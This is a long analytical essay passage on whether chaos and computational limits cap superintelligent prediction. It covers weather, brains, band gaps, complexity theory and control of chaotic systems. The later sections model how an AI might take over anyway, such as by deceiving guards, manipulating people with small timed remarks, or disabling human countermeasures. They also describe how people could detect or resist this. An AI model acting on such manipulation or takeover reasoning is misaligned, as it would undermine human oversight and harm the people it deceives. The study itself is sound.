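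Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing growth to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has versions with different time steps. Small errors grew much faster, and more realistically, in the one-hour version than in the 24-hour version, but the one-hour version's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The team also tested networks on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only coarse data on the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks given everything.

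This conflicts with the idea that a superintelligence would predict the world by simulating it in ever finer detail. A forecaster may predict next week's weather better by learning the average effect of gusts than by following each gust.

### Chaos in the brain

Most of the arguments about AI depend more on predicting people than on predicting weather. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at every scale from molecules to societies, and concludes that all or nearly all of these scales allow both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour.

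A squid's giant nerve fibre can settle down, fire regularly or fire chaotically, depending on the voltage and the chemicals around it. Some of the experiments used conditions that no living squid would meet. The retina's response to a flashing light also changes as the flashes get faster. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Its response repeats every two flashes above 9 and every four above 12. Above 15 it is chaotic, and people report that the light flickers. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it knows.

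The evidence for whole brains is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary brain waves are chaotic or noisy. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during a seizure. In a network of guinea pig neurons, it doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A Lyapunov time is about 1.44 doubling times, so it is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for the seizures and 7 to 14 milliseconds for the guinea pig neurons.

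How long a copy of a chaotic brain keeps matching the original depends on the copy's initial error as well as the Lyapunov time. AI Impacts treats the Lyapunov time alone as the horizon when it infers that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching within about a second, wherever the brain is chaotic. If the initial error is a billionth of the error you can tolerate, it can double 30 times before it becomes too large. That takes 9 to 15 seconds at the rate of a seizure, or less than a third of a second at the rate of the guinea pig neurons. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to ordinary thought, but if a similar rate does, the copy's detailed activity would differ from the original's long before the end of a conversation.

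It is less clear how soon the two would *behave* differently. For the motion of atoms to change what a person does, chaos has to amplify it at every scale in between. If the fluctuations average out at some scale, such as that of whole neurons, then errors below that scale don't matter and a good copy stays accurate for longer. AI Impacts couldn't show that chaos amplifies the motion at every scale, but thinks it likely does in at least some part of the brain some of the time.

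Much of what people do can also be predicted despite large errors about the details. If a woman has to catch the nine o'clock train, and a perfect copy of her has to do the same in a perfect copy of the street, their neurons may be firing in quite different patterns within a minute, but both will still catch the train. If one drops her keys, she picks them up and walks faster. Someone pursuing a goal corrects small disturbances that chaos would amplify, so you can often predict that people will get what they want without predicting how. Habits are similar. Averages can also be predictable when individual choices aren't, as with the friend who picks the Thai place on half of all Fridays.

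AI Impacts adds that people predict each other partly by imagining themselves in each other's position, which works because their brains are alike. It suggests that this might beat simulating every neuron, just as historical averages beat a detailed weather model once the forecast runs past the Lyapunov time. Weather forecasts actually beat the averages for many Lyapunov times, but the general idea looks better now than it did in 2023, given how well coarse weather models work. Machines learned those models from data, and an AI could presumably learn a coarse model of people the same way, so human intuition isn't necessarily the best one.

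### When even the odds are unpredictable

Chaos often leaves the odds predictable, but Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos that don't.

In *non-stationary* chaos, the odds change unpredictably. Suppose your friend gets talking to a stranger on a bus and becomes a vegetarian. Your record of the past year's Fridays is now a poor guide, and you could have foreseen the change only by predicting that conversation.

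In *multistable* chaos, a system can settle into several different patterns, and a tiny difference at the start can decide which. Someone who moves to a new city might walk into whichever restaurant has a free table on the first night, like it, and keep going back for ten years. The odds of where they eat during those ten years then depend on who happened to leave a table at eight o'clock that first night. Multistability is more than a theoretical possibility for brains, since some networks of neurons jump rapidly between two chaotic states with different statistics.

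A forecaster who knows that one person in fifty becomes a vegetarian each year can include that in the odds, which will then be correct but less informative. Forecasters can't do this when nobody can learn how likely the changes are, perhaps because each kind happens only once, as with some revolutions. Heninger and Johnson don't claim to know how much of human behaviour is like this. They also note that some patterns persist even in complicated chaos, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

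### What this implies about headroom

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that on some tasks a superintelligence couldn't do much better than people. They have three reservations. First, many of the systems people care about have so many variables that it is hard to prove whether, or when, they are chaotic. Second, people can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, as engineers do when they design roads that keep traffic flowing smoothly, or chips in which stray atomic motion doesn't turn a 0 into a 1. Third, people can sometimes control which pattern a chaotic system follows. This last possibility matters a lot to people who think chaos wouldn't stop an AI from taking over, which is the view *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* takes. Heninger and Johnson conclude that truly unpredictable systems are rarer than chaotic ones.

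These concessions are large, but the argument is still strong for particular forecasts, such as the path of a pinball after 30 bounces or the weather in London on a given day next spring. It is much weaker for a broad task like running a company, which involves many forecasts, only some of which chaos makes unreliable.

A low limit on prediction can also be well above human performance. Someone who judges the pinball's position by eye, to within a millimetre, can predict about two bounces, while Heninger's limit is twelve. How much that difference matters depends on what a player could do with ten extra bounces.

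### Does unpredictability make general AI impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith draw a far stronger conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence to worry about. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software.
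2. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. So artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine as broadly capable as a person, is impossible.

They support step 3 with more than chaos. They argue that the usual statistical methods fail because averaging over a complex system loses information that matters, and because the system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two.

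Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that they rule out only known kinds of mathematics, and that they would need a proof covering every possible kind. This is fair, but it would be a weak defence on its own, because the unknown mathematics it relies on might not exist.

His objection to step 1 is better. Emulating a brain means going through the same internal steps, whereas most AI researchers only want a machine that does the same things, by whatever steps work. There is also no generic brain to emulate. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall within that range. Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine needs exact predictions to replace people at complex tasks in natural surroundings, but people make inexact predictions all the time, and human drivers have accidents.

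They treat mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Their claim that there is no way to sample adequate training material for language has also held up poorly, since language models trained on samples of text now converse fluently about almost anything. The models' fluency doesn't settle whether they have general intelligence, but it suggests that a system can handle language without a predictive model of anyone's brain.

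Heninger and Johnson argue more modestly that the difficulty of emulating a brain sets an upper limit on the difficulty of building general AI, because an emulated brain could do whatever a brain can do. If chaos makes emulation much harder, or impossible, that limit rises or disappears. They are right, but this should lower the confidence only of people who expected general AI because they expected brain emulation. Heninger and Johnson also think it plausible that some human skills depend on chaos amplifying the motion of atoms, in which case an ordinary computer might struggle to reproduce those skills.

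A commenter on the LessWrong version of Heninger and Johnson's post answers this well. Brains let people travel to the moon and survive in Antarctica, and there must be an intelligible reason they can do such unlikely things. Presumably they run learning algorithms that pick up regularities in the world, and a programmer could write code that works on the same principles. The commenter argues that chaos can't be an essential part of those algorithms, because it has no predictable useful effects beyond those of a random number generator.

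The evidence from rabbits suggests that this last step is slightly hasty. Their brains seem to store each familiar smell as a regular pattern hidden within the chaos, which lets them recall it fast, and random numbers alone wouldn't do that. But a computer can run chaotic equations as well as generate random numbers, and it can get physical randomness from electrical noise if it needs it. It couldn't reproduce exactly what a particular rabbit's brain will do next, but it wouldn't have to in order to recognise smells, since rabbits do so without matching one another's brains.

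## Computation and what cannot be simulated in time

A forecaster with perfect data about a non-chaotic system would still have to do the calculation. titotal's sequel on the limits of deduction is mostly about this difficulty. The password example comes from that sequel, but its main example is from titotal's own field.

### The band gap

In many solids there is a range of energies that no electron can have. The width of that range, called the band gap, determines the colour of an LED and the light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1%, given its chemical makeup and crystal structure.

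The relevant law is the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century. But electrons repel one another, so nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time. The wavefunction, which the equation describes, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. To store it, you could divide space into a grid with K points in each of three dimensions. One electron can then be at any of K³ points, so N electrons have

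(K³)^N = K^(3N)

possible arrangements. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With only ten grid points per dimension, their wavefunction takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is just the storage, before anyone solves anything.

Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), works with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But nobody knows the exact formula for the part of the energy that covers the subtler ways electrons affect one another. The simplest substitute, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly, and often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW does much better, but its computing time typically grows as N⁴,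 compared with N³ for LDA.

titotal imagines a 128-core machine that needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and assumes for simplicity that the methods differ only in their exponents.

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Computer scientists usually count both kinds of growth as manageable because neither is exponential, but a calculation that takes 19,000 years is still impractical. Even GW doesn't achieve accuracy to within 1%. In the comparison titotal uses, the best version of GW was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. The question about 1% accuracy was a trick question, because no practical method could guarantee it.

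### Cheaper, but not much more accurate

The 19,000-year estimate from titotal was already out of date. *Swift GW beyond 10,000 electrons using fractured stochastic orbitals* (Vlček, Li and colleagues, 2018) reported GW calculations for more than 10,000 electrons in under 2,000 core-hours. That is about 16 hours on 128 cores, roughly ten million times faster than the estimate.

The N⁴ comes from adding up contributions from very many pairs of electron states. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, review how physicists reduced the exponent, first to about 3 and then to 2.4. Their method, like the one from 2018, replaces most of the sums with averages over random combinations of states, much as a poll can sample a thousand people however large the country is. The computation required grows only slightly faster than N. Using about 1,000 graphics processors, they handled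 a cluster of silicon and hydrogen with 35,144 electrons in minutes. By titotal's arithmetic, the same calculation would take the 128-core machine 2.9 million years. The random sampling adds an error of up to 0.03 electronvolts (eV), the unit for band gaps, to GW's own error.

Small cases now take little computation too. The method in *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) can do a full GW calculation for a material a few atoms thick in about a day on a laptop, though one with 192 gigabytes of memory.

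Accuracy has improved much less. titotal expected machine learning mainly to speed up existing approximations, and some of the new work does only that. The network in *Deep Learning GW Quasiparticle Hamiltonians for Many-Body Excited-State Electronic Structure at Scale* (2026) predicts GW results directly from atomic positions, so it inherits GW's errors.

titotal also allowed that someone might find a better formula for the unknown part of DFT. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) presents a learned formula called Skala, which beats more expensive methods across a broad range of chemistry at the cost of cheap DFT. That is a real gain in accuracy, but for chemistry rather than for band gaps. According to *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026), this part of DFT is still the main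 approximation whose error nobody can control.

Carvalho, Marif and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering titotal's question in *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps*. They trained a network on measured band gaps to predict the error in a DFT calculation, then subtracted the predicted error. On materials outside the training set, this halved the average error of a method that takes little compute, to 0.47 eV. The median gap in their data is 2.2 eV, so the remaining error is about a fifth of a typical gap, whereas titotal asked for a hundredth.

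For many materials, nobody could check whether a prediction was within 1% anyway. Carvalho and colleagues found more than one published measurement for 249 of their 752 materials, and the highest and lowest values typically differed by 0.20 eV, or nine times the error titotal would allow. (Some of this is probably missing data about impurities and temperature.)

So titotal was wrong about how much computation is needed but is still right about the accuracy. titotal also argues that there is a hard mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. There must be one, but nobody knows where it is. One particular way of writing down a complete wavefunction takes 10^84 numbers, but a band gap is a single number. When a commenter pointed out that AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, had beaten decades of hand-made approximations, titotal replied that the limit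 for proteins had simply been higher than people thought. The same may be true of band gaps, though it would be rash to assume so, since the two problems needn't be equally hard. Still, the failures of human physicists don't show how accurate a superintelligence could be.

### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues more generally in *Can AI Solve Science?* that some calculations have no shortcut. He calls a system computationally irreducible if finding out what it will do takes as much work as running it step by step.

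Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells where a fixed rule determines each new row from the last. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions hold. When started from a single black cell, rule 30 produces a pattern that looks largely random, though Wolfram had assumed that such simple rules would behave simply. The difficulty of predicting this pattern doesn't come from measurement error, because you know the first row exactly and can apply the rule without rounding.

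Wolfram argues that predicting a system is itself a computation. He thinks that nearly all complex systems, including brains and AIs, carry out equally sophisticated computations, so a predictor can't systematically reach the result before the system does. He supports this hypothesis with examples, but it may be wrong about any particular system.

Wolfram also thinks that an irreducible system always contains infinitely many reducible pockets, which are aspects of its behaviour that you can predict with little work. For example, the air pressure in a tyre is easy to calculate, even though nobody could follow every molecule. Science has mostly worked in such pockets, and he expects AI to help find more of them.

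In one experiment he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to continue the pattern. The network was usually right where the pattern was simple and only vaguely right elsewhere. It had about 800,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find.

The argument has two gaps when people use it against AI prediction. First, irreducibility stops a predictor from skipping steps, but a fast computer can still run through the same steps sooner than a slow system does. That speed doesn't make it feasible to simulate the whole world atom by atom, given what simulating just 28 electrons requires. Second, the theory doesn't tell you in advance whether the question you care about lies in a pocket of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. The coarse weather models that learned from past data found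 a useful shortcut without tracking every gust.

### Does complexity make AI weak?

Other critics rely on complexity theory, which studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. With sixty cities, there are about 7 × 10^79 possible routes. The problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case exactly would also give fast methods for solving a huge class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

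Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument from critics such as Ramez Naam, who used it against the idea of rapid self-improvement. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks unless they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
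5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So AIs will make little difference, even if they become the best agents and there are many of them.

Gwern accepts the logic but thinks that each of the first five steps is questionable or false.

Complexity results usually describe the worst case, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. Programmers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. Approximate methods can handle many more. titotal mentions a fast one that guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. By 2007, people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest.

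An agent can also make a problem easier by changing its environment. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need better vision if someone sticks barcodes to the floor to guide it.

The idea that the best agent can be only slightly ahead ignores the actual speed of the machines. Complexity theory deliberately leaves out constant factors, such as how well someone wrote the program and what hardware it runs on, and these can differ by orders of magnitude. A powerful agent could also acquire thousands or millions of times more computing power. How much that helps depends on the problem:

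| If the cost grows as | A million times more computing power lets you solve |
| --- | --- |
| N | problems a million times larger |
| N³ | problems 100 times larger |
| N⁴ | problems 32 times larger |
| 2^N | problems with 20 more items |

Gwern's point about hardware is therefore strong for calculating band gaps but weak for problems that need exponentially more computation as they get larger, where a millionfold improvement helps about as little as it does in pinball.

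But the same limits apply to people. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that even if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, that wouldn't distinguish humans from machines. To defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that worked better than the imperfect ones people got from evolution, not a general solution to such problems. Nathan Myhrvold, another of the critics, argued that mathematically hard problems would always leave work for people, but in the same passage he named chess and Go as games that computers had mastered. Gwern notes that both games are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant.

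Small advantages can also add up. Based on the ratings in Gwern's example, the chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Ignoring draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Anyone who has such a program can copy it, so the total effect of AI doesn't depend on how far ahead any single copy is.

Gwern says that any one of these objections defeats the argument. That is true of the argument as he reconstructs it, because it relies on every step, but the objections leave open a narrower claim that some particular task might still be too hard for any AI. Gwern says that anyone who wants to set such limits needs a much more detailed analysis of tasks, resources and consequences. titotal attempts part of this analysis for band gaps, and that work also shows how easy it is to mistake the computation one algorithm needs for the computation the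 task needs.

### When a hardness assumption falls

Computational hardness gives its best protection in cryptography, because designers look for problems where typical cases are hard and a nearly correct key doesn't work. But they usually rely on the belief that nobody will find a faster method, and in 2026 AI overturned some beliefs of this kind.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of failed attempts to lower either exponent, theoretical computer scientists made it a standard assumption for each problem that nobody could. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic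 APSP*. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm they used, and they then simplified and strengthened it. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.

The new method for 3SUM makes almost no practical difference yet. It reduces the number of steps by a factor of n^0.0008, where n is the length of the list. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2%. Halving the number of steps would require a list of 2^1250, or about 10^376, numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". They expect better exponents to follow, but for now the textbook method is almost certainly faster on any list that fits in a computer.

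Researchers had shown that a faster method for any of a large number of problems would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths, and took this as evidence that all those problems were hard. The result removes that evidence. Some of the problems, including one used to compare the structures of RNA molecules, are equivalent to 3SUM or shortest paths, so they can now be solved faster too. For others, the implication holds in only one direction, so the result doesn't provide a faster method. For instance, nobody has a faster way to tell whether three of n points lie on a line, but there is no longer the same reason to think it impossible. The result doesn't affect the belief that checking whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be true takes about 2^n steps in the worst case.

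The other example is HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

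HAWK's larger keys are still impractical to attack, however. Halving a key's strength reduces the steps needed to break it from 2^b to 2^(b/2). That number is still exponential, so the underlying problem remains hard, and doubling the key size restores the protection. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that needing larger keys spoils HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency.

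These results weaken any argument that a superintelligence couldn't do something because no human has found a fast way to do it. Claude's algorithm for 3SUM builds on mathematics from 1981 and 1982, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. Green says that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics either, only a more thorough use of known tools. But neither discovery made an exponential problem easy, and neither gives a reason to expect that more intelligence always will.

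### How exact does the answer have to be?

When someone argues that an AI could or couldn't compute something, it helps to ask whether the AI needs an exact answer, a good approximation, or only a better answer than its rivals have.

Forging a digital signature requires an exact answer. Computational hardness can stop even a superintelligence from finding it, as long as the underlying problem is as hard as assumed and the AI can't steal the key instead.

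Searching for new materials requires only a good approximation. titotal describes how physicists start with thousands of candidates, discard perhaps 90% of them with a rough calculation, run a more careful one on the rest, and make the last few in a laboratory. A 20% error may be acceptable in the first round, but it could cause a plan to fail if the plan has to work without any testing, as in the nanofactory story.

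A delivery company that wants to undercut a competitor needs only shorter routes than the competitor's. It may gain a lot if the competitor plans its routes by hand, but if both companies are already within 0.05% of the best possible routes, even a superintelligence could gain almost nothing from better ones.

The same question applies to predicting people. titotal imagines a crude brain of 100 billion neurons, each either on or off, and lets 1% of them differ from a known template. That leaves 2^1,000,000,000 possible brains, so no AI could find the right one by trying them all. But titotal grants that a rough model can be useful and an AI could probably work out someone's age and education from a week of chat. That might be enough to choose the more persuasive of two arguments.

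## The reply that control and advantage matter more than prediction

Chaos and computationally hard problems limit what anyone can work out in advance. But an AI pursuing a goal can also act, check the result and act again, and it may only have to do this better than the people who oppose it. If so, an AI could be dangerous without predicting very far ahead.

The most forceful version of this reply is in a long comment under the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Gwern appears to have written it, since it links to *Hacking Pinball High Scores* and contains several of the same tricks. Heninger had claimed that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Gwern calls this a non sequitur because it draws a conclusion about skill from a calculation about a ball that nobody touches. The number of bounces is irrelevant if Heninger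 would have drawn the same conclusion from any number, so Gwern asks whether 13 bounces instead of 12, or 120, or 1,200, would have proved that skill has no limit.

### How experts play pinball

Heninger himself says that expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers, and then do it again. One LessWrong reader quotes Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and that they stop mainly because they get tired. Gwern's claim may be exaggerated, but the strategy is clearly a good one.

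Catching the ball in pinball works because it removes the accumulated error. Once the ball lies still against the flipper, its earlier path no longer matters, and the player only has to predict the next shot. If 95% of shots come back safely and the rest lose the ball, the ball lasts 20 shots on average. If 99.9% come back safely, it lasts 1,000 shots on average, even though the player did not know at the start exactly where the ball would be during the last one.

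Heninger's limit applies to the game he analysed, in which the player launches the ball once and then can only watch. He was wrong to extend it to pinball skill in general. He notes that expert play is rather boring, and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to make the game chaotic again. AI Impacts also grants that an AI could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

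An agent can also ignore the rules. *Hacking Pinball High Scores* lists dozens of ways to convince someone that you got a high score. You could push the ball around with compressed air, bribe the machine's owner to edit the score table, or change your name to the current record holder's. Chaos theory doesn't rule out any of these. Many need access to the machine, though, and others rely on fooling a judge, which means predicting a person instead of the ball. That is often easier, but the judge can become suspicious.

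### Holding a chaotic system still

Experts mostly avoid the chaos, but you can also control it directly. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to do this with small changes to a single adjustable setting. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many cycles, and it would repeat any one of them forever if it were exactly on it. But the cycles are unstable, like a broomstick balanced on a fingertip, so the system always drifts away. The method is to wait until the system comes close to a cycle you like, and then keep nudging it back.

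The logistic map is a simple example. It is often used as a toy model of an animal population:

x' = r·x·(1 − x),

where x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, x' is next year's, and r depends on how fast the animals breed. At r = 3.8, the population jumps around chaotically between about 0.18 and 0.95. But if it is ever exactly 1 − 1/3.8 ≈ 0.7368, it stays there.

Suppose the population is a small amount e above that fixed point. Next year's deviation is then about

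(2 − r)·e = −1.8e.

The error changes sign and grows 1.8-fold every year. An error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 in about eight years, and after that you can't predict much about the population.

Now suppose you can adjust r a little each year, perhaps by putting out food. Raising r by d raises next year's population by about 0.7368 × 0.2632 × d ≈ 0.194d. To cancel the deviation of −1.8e, you need 0.194d = 1.8e, or

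d ≈ 9.28e.

Each year you count the animals, work out how far the population is from 0.7368, and change r by 9.28 times that difference. If your count is wrong by up to 0.001, next year's population can miss the fixed point by as much as about 1.8 × 0.001. The errors don't build up, because you count again each year. The population stays within about 0.002 of the fixed point for as long as you continue, and you never have to change r by as much as 1%.

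Controlling this population lets you forecast it for a thousand years instead of about eight, because you can intervene each year to make the forecast come true.

Ott and colleagues also showed that you don't need to know the system's equations, because you can estimate what you need from a record of its past behaviour. According to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), the method has worked on a magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction. Chaos even helps in one respect, because small changes to a chaotic system let you choose between different cycles, according to lecture notes from Caltech. If a system already has a stable cycle, small changes only alter that cycle slightly.

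The method can be slow. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) uses the same rule, with the same r of 3.8, to steady a model economy driven by the logistic map. The simulation allowed r to change by at most 0.08, so the corrections could begin only when x came within 0.0086 of the fixed point. The control came on at about step 50, but the economy didn't settle until about step 150. A smaller limit on the change in r would have meant a longer wait. In lecture slides on a related way of using chaos to reach a target, Bradley warns that it is "not for time-critical applications".

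The control stopped at about step 280, and the irregular motion returned by about step 340. An error of 10^-16, about the size of a computer's rounding error, takes roughly 60 steps to reach 0.1. A simulation can measure x almost perfectly, so very little error remained when the control stopped. If someone's counts were off by 0.001, the irregular motion would return within about seven steps. If the counts were off by more than about 0.003, an allowance of 0.08 might not be enough to hold the population at all.

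### How much prediction does control need?

Gwern, in his comment, adds the example of fusion reactors. Their hot plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds without control. The systems that hold it in place aren't very clever, but they are very fast. (They control the plasma's overall position and shape, not every swirl inside it.) He concludes that speed, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. In an extreme case, you can keep a pendulum balanced upside down by vibrating its base fast enough, without measuring anything. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* uses a similar example.

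In the comments on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader described chaotic systems as "steerable", because a tiny push now can have a huge effect later. Another replied that no agent can control more than it can predict. Both have a point. According to the formula for the prediction horizon, a push grows at the same rate as an error of the same size. If your push is smaller than your uncertainty about the system, it will still change what happens, but you can't know how. To steer towards an outcome you have chosen, you need a push larger than your uncertainty.

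The corrections to r pass this test, but a butterfly's wingbeat doesn't, because nobody knows the state of the atmosphere precisely enough. Gwern argues that if a wingbeat can cause a hurricane, there must be some other point where a wingbeat could stop one. That may be true, but finding that point would require the kind of forecast that chaos rules out. He also says that a system that is very sensitive in some places must be very insensitive in others, but Heninger's calculation is a counterexample. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so the ball's motion is sensitive everywhere until it leaves the disks.

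Gwern has a better suggestion for hurricanes, which is to change tax and insurance policy decades in advance so that fewer people live on exposed coasts. This requires statistical prediction of which coasts hurricanes tend to hit, but not prediction of any particular hurricane.

Control can still depend on prediction, so one reviewer of the pinball post goes too far in saying that the difficulty of predicting something is unrelated to the difficulty of controlling it. Rindzevičiūtė, a historian of cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century science of control), writes that its control mechanism was based on probabilistic prediction. Someone holding the population at 0.7368 still has to predict it, but only one year ahead and only near that value.

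This also means that the limits on prediction would restrict an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, more than an agent that acts in the world. But another commenter pointed out that you could ask even an oracle for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

### What a small edge is worth

The other half of the reply is that an AI only needs to outperform people, not overcome the physical limits on prediction. Being good at winning is also different from being good at forecasting. Gwern says from memory that, beyond a certain strength, Go programs got worse at predicting who would win games between human professionals, even though their own play was superhuman.

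Even an edge far smaller than a chess program's edge over Carlsen adds up if the contest is long enough. Suppose a player has a 55% chance of winning each round, independently of the others, and whoever wins more rounds wins the match.

| Rounds in the match | Chance that the better player wins |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

In a match of 101 rounds, the better player wins 55.55 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Winning the match takes 51 rounds, which is about one standard deviation below that average.

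This arithmetic assumes that the player can lose some rounds and still come out ahead. An AI that trades shares can get rich while losing on 45% of its trades. But if a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, such as deceiving ten guards in a row, even a 90% chance at each step gives the whole plan only a 35% chance. The rounds may not be independent either, since a human opponent who keeps losing will probably try something different.

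The starting position matters too. A commenter on the pinball post observed that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. People currently have most of the stones, in that they own the power stations and the factories and can switch computers off. Another commenter replied that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can. If that continues, the human advantage is temporary, whatever chaos does. (People would also have AI tools of their own, which is the part of the contest that Barak and Edelman emphasise.)

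### Does the argument from chaos prove too much?

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* raises a different objection. It boils the argument from chaos down to something like this:

1. Achieving goals requires plans, and plans require good predictions.
2. Chaotic systems are common, and nobody can predict them well.
3. So nobody can plan more than a limited amount.
4. So superintelligence is impossible.

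If you replace "superintelligence" with "humans" in the last line, the argument proves equally well that humans are impossible. But humans exist, and they have built cities, eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon in a chaotic world, so something must be wrong with the argument.

A defender of the argument could answer that humans have already found nearly all of the regularities in the world and that what remains is mostly chaos, so a superintelligence would have little left to exploit. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that this would be very hard to show, because the evidence would have to allow for the progress people still expect to make and rule out every way of getting around or altering a chaotic system. Without such evidence, there is no principled reason to be confident that little regularity remains.

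The objection is strong against anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless, but it is weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who never drew that conclusion. They claim that the best possible performance on particular tasks is low. The existence of humans is no evidence against that claim, since humans can't do those tasks either.

If nobody knows how much regularity remains, nobody should be sure there is enough for an AI to take over the world either. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* says flatly that the limits wouldn't stop an AI from doing so, but that claim needs more support than the objection can give. Human success also took a lot of feedback. People learned to build bridges over thousands of years, by building many and seeing which fell down. Their record shows what agents in a chaotic world can do if they get to try again, but it is much weaker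 evidence of what an agent could do on its first attempt.

### Which threats allow a second try?

An agent that controls something instead of predicting it usually has to keep measuring it and almost always has to keep acting on it. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but notes that they would have to adjust their actions every day as the uncertainties grow. An AI that loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it, just as control of the animal population is lost about seven years after the last correction. One commenter suggested that if manipulating someone took constant small adjustments, a retreat in the countryside might be enough for that person to think clearly again.

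Staying in contact also gives people more chances to notice what the AI is doing. They might overlook one odd remark, but a thousand well-timed remarks form a pattern, which is easier to detect if somebody keeps the logs.

People can also push back on purpose, unlike an animal population in a toy model. A commenter under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that opponents with faster feedback could cancel an AI's small interventions using much less intelligence than the AI needed to plan them, unless it could disable them first. They could also make themselves unpredictable by basing some decisions on random numbers. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die can expect to break even against any opponent, however intelligent. That protection disappears if the opponent can see the move as it is being made. Gwern mentions a robot that wins without predicting the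 human's choice, by watching their hand with a high-speed camera and responding before they can tell that it has cheated.

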